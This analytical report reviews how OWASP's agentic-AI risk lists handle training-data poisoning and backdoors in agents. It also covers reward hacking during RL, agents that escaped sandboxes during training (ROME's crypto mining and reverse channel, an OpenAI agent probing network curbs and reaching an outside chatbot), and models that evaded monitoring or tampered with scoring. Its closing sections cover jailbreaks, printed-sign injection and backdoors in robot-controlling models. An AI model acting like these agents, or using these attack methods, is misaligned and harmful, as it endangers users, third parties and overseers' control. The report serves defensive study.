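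Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if any run contained the command, so these percentages are not the chance that a single task goes wrong. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 runs would mean about 8% per run. If some prompts are much more vulnerable than others, the average per run is higher. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger.

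The figure of 250 documents does not apply to agents either. The full amount of poison, 0.1% of this data set, is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, about the same volume of text as the 250 longer ones in the gibberish experiment, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Results vary a lot between runs. With the full amount, the run they used for this comparison reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%. They did not test the ordinary trigger with smaller amounts.

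The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. Those that imitated a conversation between a user and a backdoored agent worked poorly, with 3.2% for the ordinary trigger, while the 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned way of responding but leaves intact what the model has learned as fact about the world. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out of training data, because they contain no odd format to search for.

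Further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase an agent's backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check which outcome occurred, and so can't rely on clean training to remove a backdoor.

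### Poisoning an agent's own traces

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far fewer samples. BadAgent, an early demonstration, trained agents to download malware or buy a product of the attacker's choice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that BadAgent succeeded more than 85% of the time with no more than 500 malicious examples, but that these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. An attacker would rarely control that much of a developer's data.

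In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used more realistic amounts of tampered data. They used two standard tests: τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers through software tools, and WebArena, where it does tasks on websites. The backdoor made the agent send private information to an outside server. They tried three routes into the training data, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

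| What the attacker does | Success on τ-Bench | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies poisoned traces | 97.1% with 100 traces | 99.1% with 454 traces |
| Supplies a backdoored model, which the developer fine-tunes on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Plants text where another agent is collecting traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned traces |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, but the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 traces to 97.1% with 100. A developer who tested with too few traces could easily conclude, wrongly, that the attack doesn't work.

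The third and newest route is through a "teacher" agent. To save money, many developers use a strong agent to collect traces and then train a smaller model on them. An attacker can tamper with these traces without access to the data set, just by controlling a page or tool that the teacher will use. When the teacher obeys an instruction planted there, its actions are recorded in the trace, and the smaller model learns to do the same. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from direct poisoning to poisoning through the environment.

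The attack in these experiments relied on training as well as prompt injection, even though the trigger was the planted instruction itself. When Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to the smaller models before training, the models obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After training, they obeyed it 100% and 91.7% of the time.

The usual signs did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned τ-Bench agent completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before fine-tuning, so its developer would have seen an improvement. RL on 200 clean tasks raised another poisoned agent's task success from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. This is to be expected, because the score depended only on finishing the task and the trigger never appeared. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a tool that looks for backdoors in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.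 It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks.

### What do the lists tell a company that buys a model?

The agentic guide refers readers to OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. The entry warns of backdoors and lists data exfiltration and hidden command execution as possible results.

The advice is less useful to a company that rents a model through an API. Of the entry's ten mitigations, the ones that bear most directly on poisoning are tracking where data came from, vetting its vendors, keeping versions of data sets and watching the training loss. These all require access to the data or the training run, which the company doesn't have. It can attack the model in tests, which OWASP also recommends, but it would have to guess the trigger to expose the poisoning. On ordinary command-line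 tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents in Hu and colleagues' study produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

The supply chain entries treat the model as a component that might already be compromised when it is supplied. In T17, OWASP lists models first among the components through which a compromise can occur. Its mitigations include digital signatures and a bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's parts. These work well against a model altered after release, but they do little if the supplier unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. The signature would be genuine, and the inventory could correctly name a web data set of 100 billion tokens without revealing that 2,500 of its documents were planted. OWASP acknowledges the underlying problem in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, which describes models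 as "binary black boxes" for which static inspection offers little assurance.

ASI04, the supply chain entry in the agentic Top 10, extends the older supply chain entry to components that an agent loads while running, including models from public registries, according to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*. But Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained* reports that the entry's main example is an impersonated MCP tool. A team that works from that example will probably check its connectors carefully and spend much less time on where its model came from.

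Tampered training data scored 2 on the earlier 0-to-2 scale when OWASP's companion documents were included. That score is right for a team that trains models, but 1 is closer for a company that buys a model, because the company could follow all the data and provenance advice it can act on and still run a backdoored model.

The Top 10's best protection against tampered training data comes from entries on other subjects. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because the attack must eventually make the agent run a particular command, whatever the trigger was. They recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of allowed commands and human confirmation for risky steps. The Top 10's principle of least agency leads to much the same controls.

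Those controls are weaker when the harmful action looks like normal work. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the agent leaked data through a type of tool call that many business systems permit. Two guardrail models inspected the agent's inputs and actions, but the attack still succeeded every time on τ-Bench. Blocking outbound traffic to unknown servers would have stopped this version, but an attacker could instead choose an action that the company has to allow, such as sending an email through an approved account.

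### Companies that train on their own logs

OWASP can reasonably defend leaving poisoning out of the agentic Top 10, since few application teams can clean a pre-training data set. The people who can act against poisoning have their own guidance, including the poisoning entry and *Development-time threats* in OWASP's AI Exchange. Separating the guidance this way has little downside for a company that uses a bought model unchanged and limits the agent's permissions.

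It works much less well for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own agents' logs. Such a company builds applications, so it would naturally use the agentic Top 10. It may not consider itself a model developer, and it may trust the logs because they come from its own systems. But the logs contain whatever the agents read, including web pages, customers' messages and the output of other companies' tools. Boisvert and colleagues' third route closely resembles this situation, although they used a teacher agent in a test environment and not a working company's records.

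Suppose a company's agent obeys a planted instruction 17% of the time, the rate for the untrained model on τ-Bench. It would produce 100 poisoned traces after about 590 encounters with the instruction. That could take a few days if the instruction is in the output of a tool the agent uses for every task. One hundred traces sufficed in a set of about 4,000, but the number needed would differ between companies. Keeping only successful sessions for training would not help much, because an agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the order.

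Screening the logs helps somewhat. The best of four guardrail models caught 69% of the poisoned traces from WebArena without flagging any clean ones. But it missed more than 370, and when Boisvert and colleagues inserted poisoned traces directly, they first saw an effect at 225. On τ-Bench, the model with the highest detection rate caught 21% of the poisoned traces and also flagged half of the harmless ones, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers.

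OWASP comes close to describing this risk in two places, each a single sentence in a separate document. A scenario in its longer guide involves an attacker manipulating an agent's self-improvement mechanisms, and the poisoning entry mentions data that gets in through prompt injection. A team that works from the Top 10 would file a planted instruction under ASI01, delete the page that contained it and close the case. If the company trains on its logs, it also has to find every session in which an agent obeyed the instruction and remove those sessions before the next round of fine-tuning.

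## What can go wrong in training without an attacker?

A company that trains a model on its own agents' logs can teach it bad habits even if no outsider has planted anything in the logs. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score, which is not always what the company wanted, and every product built on the model inherits the bad habits. An agent can also do damage during training, before anyone has tested it for release, because it already runs code and uses tools.

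### How training rewards a shortcut

RL for agents takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task, some tools and a program that scores the result. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Alibaba on its open-source coding agent ROME, describes the usual cycle. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a result, and this repeats until the attempt ends. The scoring program then gives the whole attempt a single number, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

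The score reflects only what the program checks, which in a coding task is usually whether the code passes a set of tests. An agent can pass them by fixing the bug, or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Both approaches earn the same score, so training makes both more likely. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

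A simplified model gives an idea of how fast a shortcut can take over. Suppose the agent either takes the shortcut or works honestly, and each training update changes the odds of the shortcut like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(step size × (shortcut's average score − honest work's average score))

Suppose also that the shortcut always scores 1, that honest work scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, that the step size is 0.1, and that the agent at first takes the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts.

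| How often honest work succeeds | Updates until the agent takes the shortcut half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 690 |
| 30% | About 100 |
| Never (the task is broken) | About 70 |

Real training is much noisier, but shortcuts should still spread fastest where honest work seldom earns reward. This fits the report in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, in its own training, environments that are open to cheating, or that nobody can solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The formula also implies that an agent can't learn a shortcut it never tries. More capable agents will probably try more shortcuts, which may be one reason Anthropic finds reward hacking harder to reduce as models advance.

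Developers can remove some faulty tasks before training. ROME's developers passed their data through four filters: a check for malformed tool calls, a language model that judged whether a passing attempt addressed the actual problem, a repeat run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and inspection by human experts. The experts saw only a sample, so a scoring fault that got past the three automatic filters would often have reached training.

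### How the habit spreads

A shortcut that a model learns on one kind of task can appear on others. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model it was training, called Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote the notes on tasks that didn't. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared, and changed the training environments.

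Notes to an imaginary reviewer do little harm. To see how much worse the effects could get, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of these during actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on security incidents from the summer of 2026.

The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It was willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

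The comparison with the earlier copy makes it likely that the training caused the change. RL alone is not enough to explain the result, because the public models had also been through RL, in environments that Anthropic had tried to clean up. But Anthropic's post describes the behaviour without giving rates. Another language model simulated every tool's response, so the test shows what the model would attempt but not what it could achieve. Faulty tasks were also more concentrated in the 80 environments than in an ordinary training run, which mixes them with sound ones.

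By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

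After the freeze, every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training. Anthropic reports that training on tasks designed to reward aligned behaviour can also reduce reward hacking substantially. Neither remedy is complete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use.

Anthropic suspects that leftover faults of this kind contributed to three incidents it disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The experiment supports this only in part, because it shows that a lot of reward hacking can make a model behave this way but does not link particular faults to particular incidents. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the sole cause, and points out that the models had wrongly been told in the evaluations that they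 had no internet access.

Tests before release do not reliably catch such habits. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a model for long-running tasks by the company's own staff exposed failures that its tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. Testing did work for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission.

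### Agents that keep learning in use

Some agents keep changing after release, whether by updating the underlying model, adding to their memory, writing new tools or rearranging the steps of their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls the harmful results "misevolution" and reports them for all four kinds of change, even in agents built on leading models. Safety training wore off, agents began to hack rewards after deployment, and they created and reused insecure tools. Adding instructions to the agents' prompts helped somewhat but fell far short of solving the problem.

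Suppose a customer-service agent keeps notes on which replies earned high ratings. Customers like refunds, so the notes come to favour refunds, including some that company policy forbids. Every note is accurate, and no outsider wrote any. OWASP's nearest entries are T1 (Memory Poisoning) and ASI06, which covers false material in an agent's memory. A team that follows them will look for tampering and won't find any.

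A test at launch applies only to the agent as it was then. The precautions Anthropic took in training would make sense here too: saving earlier versions, repeating the tests after the agent has changed, and returning to an earlier version if the results get worse. Few readers will get this advice from the Top 10.

### Damage during a training run

ROME's developers learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected an ordinary break-in or a misconfigured network, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several runs. When they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling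 tools and running code.

The logs showed the agent starting these actions itself. In one case it opened a remote-access channel to a machine outside the company, which could have let traffic bypass the firewall's controls on incoming connections. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks.

*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to RL and describes it as a side effect of autonomous tool use. The logs are good evidence that the agent took the actions, but there is much less evidence about why. The paper does not report how many episodes occurred, identify the tasks or explain how mining could have raised the agent's score. If mining did not raise the score, this was not reward hacking in the usual sense, and better scoring programs might not have prevented it. The developers responded by building training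 examples that pair tasks containing hidden security pitfalls with answers that avoid them. They leave a more systematic investigation to future work.

ROME's developers had planned for misbehaving agents. Their system gave each task its own sandbox and restricted each sandbox's network access. Yet the alarm came from the cloud service's security system, not from any monitoring of the training itself. A team without such a system could have finished training the agent and noticed only a higher electricity or cloud bill.

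### The September incident at OpenAI

OpenAI published a much more detailed account of an incident on 20 September 2026, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length. The agent's task was to identify a person from biographical clues. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and meant to keep it off the live internet.

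The search tool returned nothing useful. The agent tried other search engines, which failed, and then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It found a copy of the test in the stored web pages and looked there for the answer. When that failed, it probed its network restrictions, found a gap, and used it to reach a public chatbot run by another company. After a trial question about the capital of France, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four it asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

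Nobody was hurt, and the agent was only looking for an answer. The case is important because OpenAI's scoring was sound. The company states that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". But training can penalise an action only after the agent has taken it. RL depends on the agent trying things, so some forbidden actions will happen at least once before a penalty makes them less likely. That is harmless in a sealed sandbox, but if the agent has a route to the internet, the first attempt already affects somebody else's system.

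OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its containment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

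A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for alerts about likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot show within that time that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. If the limit applied to this alert, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

### Pausing a training run

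OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident and paused work on its other leading models. This was one of several interruptions in 2026, and what stopped varied considerably from one to the next.

| Company | When | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, for about a month | Changes to production RL environments | Faulty environments were outpacing the reviewers |
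| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its model Astra might have critical hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Incidents during evaluations |
| OpenAI | September, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | The incident of 20 September |
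| Anthropic | From November to January | Pre-training of its next leading model | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

According to OpenAI's own report, it paused training in September because of the gap in its network restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with a different problem: agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The two were easy to link because OpenAI disclosed those cases a few hours before it announced the pause.

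Most of OpenAI's training probably stopped for less than the reported 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed 11 days after the pause began. Counting back from 1 October gives 20 September, but that is the day OpenAI stopped the affected run, and it decided on the wider pause afterwards.

OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the company had kept a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in nearly all of these services and gained limited internet access through them. OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to train its leading models without internet access for the time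 being. The number of flaws suggests that containment in earlier training runs was much weaker than OpenAI believed.

Anthropic made similar changes during its summer pause. It built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and modified it to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later postponed pre-training by at least six weeks and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety.

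These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. A company that pauses or pays for monitoring while its competitors do not will fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite this pressure when they call for common rules.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and describe them as arguments about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

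OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was true. Neither covered what would happen after an alert, and OpenAI lost two and a half hours at that stage. A safety case is therefore only as good as its list of assumptions, which can be incomplete in the same way as a list of threats.

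The assumptions also have to fail independently. If containment fails against one escape attempt in 100, monitoring misses one in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, an agent gets out unseen once in 10,000 attempts. If whatever lets the agent out also disables the monitoring, the figure could be as high as one in 100. This is a practical concern. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

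On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for arguing that an RL run is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up their training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, and track whether a model recognises that it is in a test. Automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to disguise it.
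- **Containment.** Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service that the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a person and pause the run automatically. Agents should not be able to alter the records of what they did.

The guidelines cover only RL, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Thezvi, usually a severe critic, was unsure the measures would be enough but thought full adoption would be a great improvement.

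By November the proposal had become part of OpenAI's procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by the company, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decisions. Outsiders therefore still depend largely on OpenAI's judgement of its own evidence. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say who would enforce this.

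### Who could act on a training entry?

OWASP's T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors, and ASI10, Rogue Agents, describe agents that bad training can produce. As with poisoned data, most application builders can contain such an agent but can't fix its training. On the earlier 0-to-2 scale, the Top 10 scores 1 for harmful habits from training. It scores 0 for damage during a training run, because an agent in training is not yet part of any application.

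A list for application builders can reasonably leave out the second risk, because the people who can prevent it are those who control the environments, the training servers and the network around them. Most of these people work for model developers. A few work for cloud providers, whose security systems may be the first to detect it, as in ROME's case.

Developers' own safety frameworks address some of these risks. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared all provided for evaluations during training and set conditions for halting development. But such frameworks mostly base their requirements on what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" ability in a field such as hacking needs safeguards before deployment, and only one with "Critical" ability also needs them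 during development. The model behind the July attack on Hugging Face came from RL runs that OpenAI had begun in May and June, and OpenAI never intended to release it. On 7 August, the company first concluded that one of its models might be "Critical".

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. It covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only "in some cases". The practices that apply directly to training runs are voluntary and came later, after the incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment before the training of a new leading model begins, and to let regulators block training they consider too dangerous. Without such a law, each developer decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

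Even that law would apply only to the largest developers. ROME's makers released the agent as open source and present their training system as a way for practitioners to build customised models. Neither the leading laboratories' frameworks nor the Top 10 covers the training runs of a medium-sized company that uses RL to adapt an open model to its own work. The company's best course is to treat an agent in training as though it were already deployed. That means using the controls OWASP recommends for live agents, such as sandboxes and minimal permissions, from the first run, as well as blocking outbound traffic and having a tested automatic stop.

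## What changes when an agent controls a robot?

A sandbox and a firewall can contain an agent that only runs code. They do much less to contain an embodied agent, one whose outputs move a robot, vehicle or other physical machine, because the machine has to act in the world to be useful. OWASP's lists, even with their companion documents, scored 0 earlier on the risk of a robot arm hitting a worker. Robots have their own safety rules, which is the usual defence of that score, but those rules cover only some physical risks.

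### From camera to motor

Robots use language models in two main ways. In the first, the model acts as a planner: it receives an instruction and some information about the robot's surroundings, and chooses from a set of functions such as walking one metre or taking a picture. Conventional software then controls the motors. In the second, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements.

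*BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in such models, describes a typical robot arm that receives seven numbers from the model at each step: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper. OpenVLA, a popular open model, picks each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks its next word. The arm makes a small movement, the camera takes a new image and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps. Rare errors add up over that many steps. If an arm made a harmful movement once in 1,000 steps, and the steps were independent, about 26% of 300-step tasks would include at least one.

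A list written for software leaves out much of this chain, starting with the sensors. OWASP's longer guide mentions images, sound and video as possible inputs, but its attack scenarios mostly involve text, tools and stored data. A robot's input includes everything its camera can see, so anyone who can place an object in view can influence the robot without an account, password or network connection.

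Timing matters more too. A robot that must stop before it touches an approaching person needs a gap of roughly

gap = (person's speed + robot's speed) × (time to react + time to stop)

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to brake. With a simple sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm needs a gap of about 0.6 metres. With a model that takes a second to answer, it needs about 2.5 metres, and if the gap is smaller, even a correct answer may come too late to prevent a collision.

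Physical harm is also hard to undo. OWASP recommends restoring an earlier snapshot when an agent's memory has been poisoned, but a broken wrist can't be reversed that way. The injured person may also have no connection with the system. OWASP's entries on human factors concern users and reviewers, who work with the agent and know it is there. A pedestrian passing a delivery robot, by contrast, hasn't agreed to anything and can't see the robot's settings.

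Finally, stopping a robot can be dangerous, whereas an automatic stop was the obvious remedy for the training runs described earlier. A drone that switches off falls, and a two-legged robot that loses power can topple onto somebody. An attacker may also want the robot to stop. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) created images that made VLAs ignore their instructions and stay still, with an average success rate of 76.2% across three models. A single image often worked whatever the robot had been told to do.

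### Talking a robot into harm

Most language models refuse openly harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2024) tested jailbreaks on three systems: a driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and the Go2, a commercial robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The study used seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a person or entering a forbidden zone, and tried each method five times per task.

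| System | Direct request | Follow-up with less context | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Dolphins (plans only) | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The automated method ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, one language model wrote requests, a second judged the responses and a third checked that the robot could run the resulting code. But the middle column shows that this method was hardly necessary. After the robot dog refused to deliver a bomb, the researchers simply asked it to walk forward and sit down.

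Robey and colleagues point out that a command to walk forward is harmless in an empty corridor and harmful if somebody is standing in the way. A filter that reads only the text of the command cannot distinguish the two cases. Better refusals would not solve this, because a robot that refuses to walk forward is useless.

These tests were small and used models that are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current robots. One weakness was in the robot's design rather than in the model. The Go2's menu of functions included one that turned off its obstacle avoidance, and the researchers could get the robot to call it. A newer model might refuse more often, but it is safer to leave that function off the menu.

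*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes another problem with relying on refusals. Some models refuse a command in words but still generate the code that carries it out. A monitor that checks only the reply would record a refusal while the robot carried out the command. The survey adds that the automated jailbreaks require a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model, which limits who can use them.

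### Signs that give orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to steer systems that rely on a vision-language model to make decisions. This is prompt injection through a camera. The attacker must be able to query the same model beforehand, but does not have to talk to the robot, touch it or break into its software.

The researchers searched for sign wording, colours and positions that worked on one set of images, then tested the signs on a different set. The table shows the share of cases in which the model made the decision the attacker wanted.

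| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for a drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a particular police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drive through traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, an open model, looks more resistant, but it often made the attacker's preferred decision even with no sign in view, including a third of the time in the driving task. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign and followed the signs more reliably, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this attack easier.

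The study also tested how printed signs affected GPT-4o's commands for a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one beside the route. In one case, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash but still recommended doing so because the sign suggested that it was safe. In a simulated flight, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

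An attacker needs some preparation, because a sign's appearance affects how often it works. For the drone with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the researchers also optimised the sign's appearance.

A car is harder to defend against malicious text than an office assistant is. A company can tell its email agent never to take orders from an email, but a car has to obey some of the text it sees, including road signs and closure notices. One proposal from Burbano and colleagues is to discourage the model from recognising text in images, but this could make a vehicle miss a real warning.

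### Backdoors and disturbed images in VLAs

A VLA learns from recorded demonstrations, so an attacker can poison it much as they would a language model. In *BadVLA*, the attacker controls the training and links a trigger, such as a red mug, to abnormal movements. On one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored arm succeeded 96.7% of the time without the mug and never with it. The attacker could make the arm fail but could not choose what it did instead.

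Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared several attacks on three models. By poisoning 4% of the demonstrations, they also built a backdoor that makes the robot arm carry out a whole sequence of actions the attacker chooses. They tried three of the attacks on a real arm, in 200 trials.

| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Real arm with π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printed patch makes the task fail | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% | 42.5% |
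| An altered image freezes the arm | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% | Not tested |
| A backdoor opens the gripper | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| A backdoor runs a chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The first three columns are averages from simulation. On the same model, only the gripper attack did worse in the real world than in simulation, although Li and colleagues write that the attacks did worse there. The freezing results average 76.2%, the same as in *FreezeVLA*. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang co-wrote both studies.

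The 42.5% for the patch is hard to interpret because it counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. Without a trigger, the arm with the chosen-sequence backdoor completed only 60% of its real-world tasks. If an untampered arm also fails about 40% of the time, the patch made almost no difference. The simulations have the same problem. On the hardest set of tasks, backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed 77% to 86% of tasks without a trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that failures may come from the model's own limits and call for better measures.

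The chosen-sequence results are stronger evidence, because an arm is unlikely to perform a particular long sequence by accident. The arm performed the chosen sequence in half of the real trials with the trigger. In one version, it was only supposed to put a piece of fried chicken on a plate, but the same method could apply to a more dangerous object.

None of the defences tested was satisfactory. A language model that screened instructions for triggers cut the backdoor's average success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction cut it to zero, but the robot then also failed at all its normal tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) is about backdoors meant to persist after a buyer fine-tunes the model, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) is about backdoors that can be suppressed. Either property would make testing a bought model less informative.

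### An ordinary flaw in the Unitree robots

A robot can also be insecure for reasons unrelated to its AI. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the Go2 and the G1 humanoid. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and all used the same built-in encryption keys. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could take full control of a robot's computer. The compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby.

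Security engineers have warned against shared, built-in keys for decades. This case was unusual because the compromised computer was a robot that could walk. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that an attacker who compromises one node of a connected system can now cause physical harm remotely.

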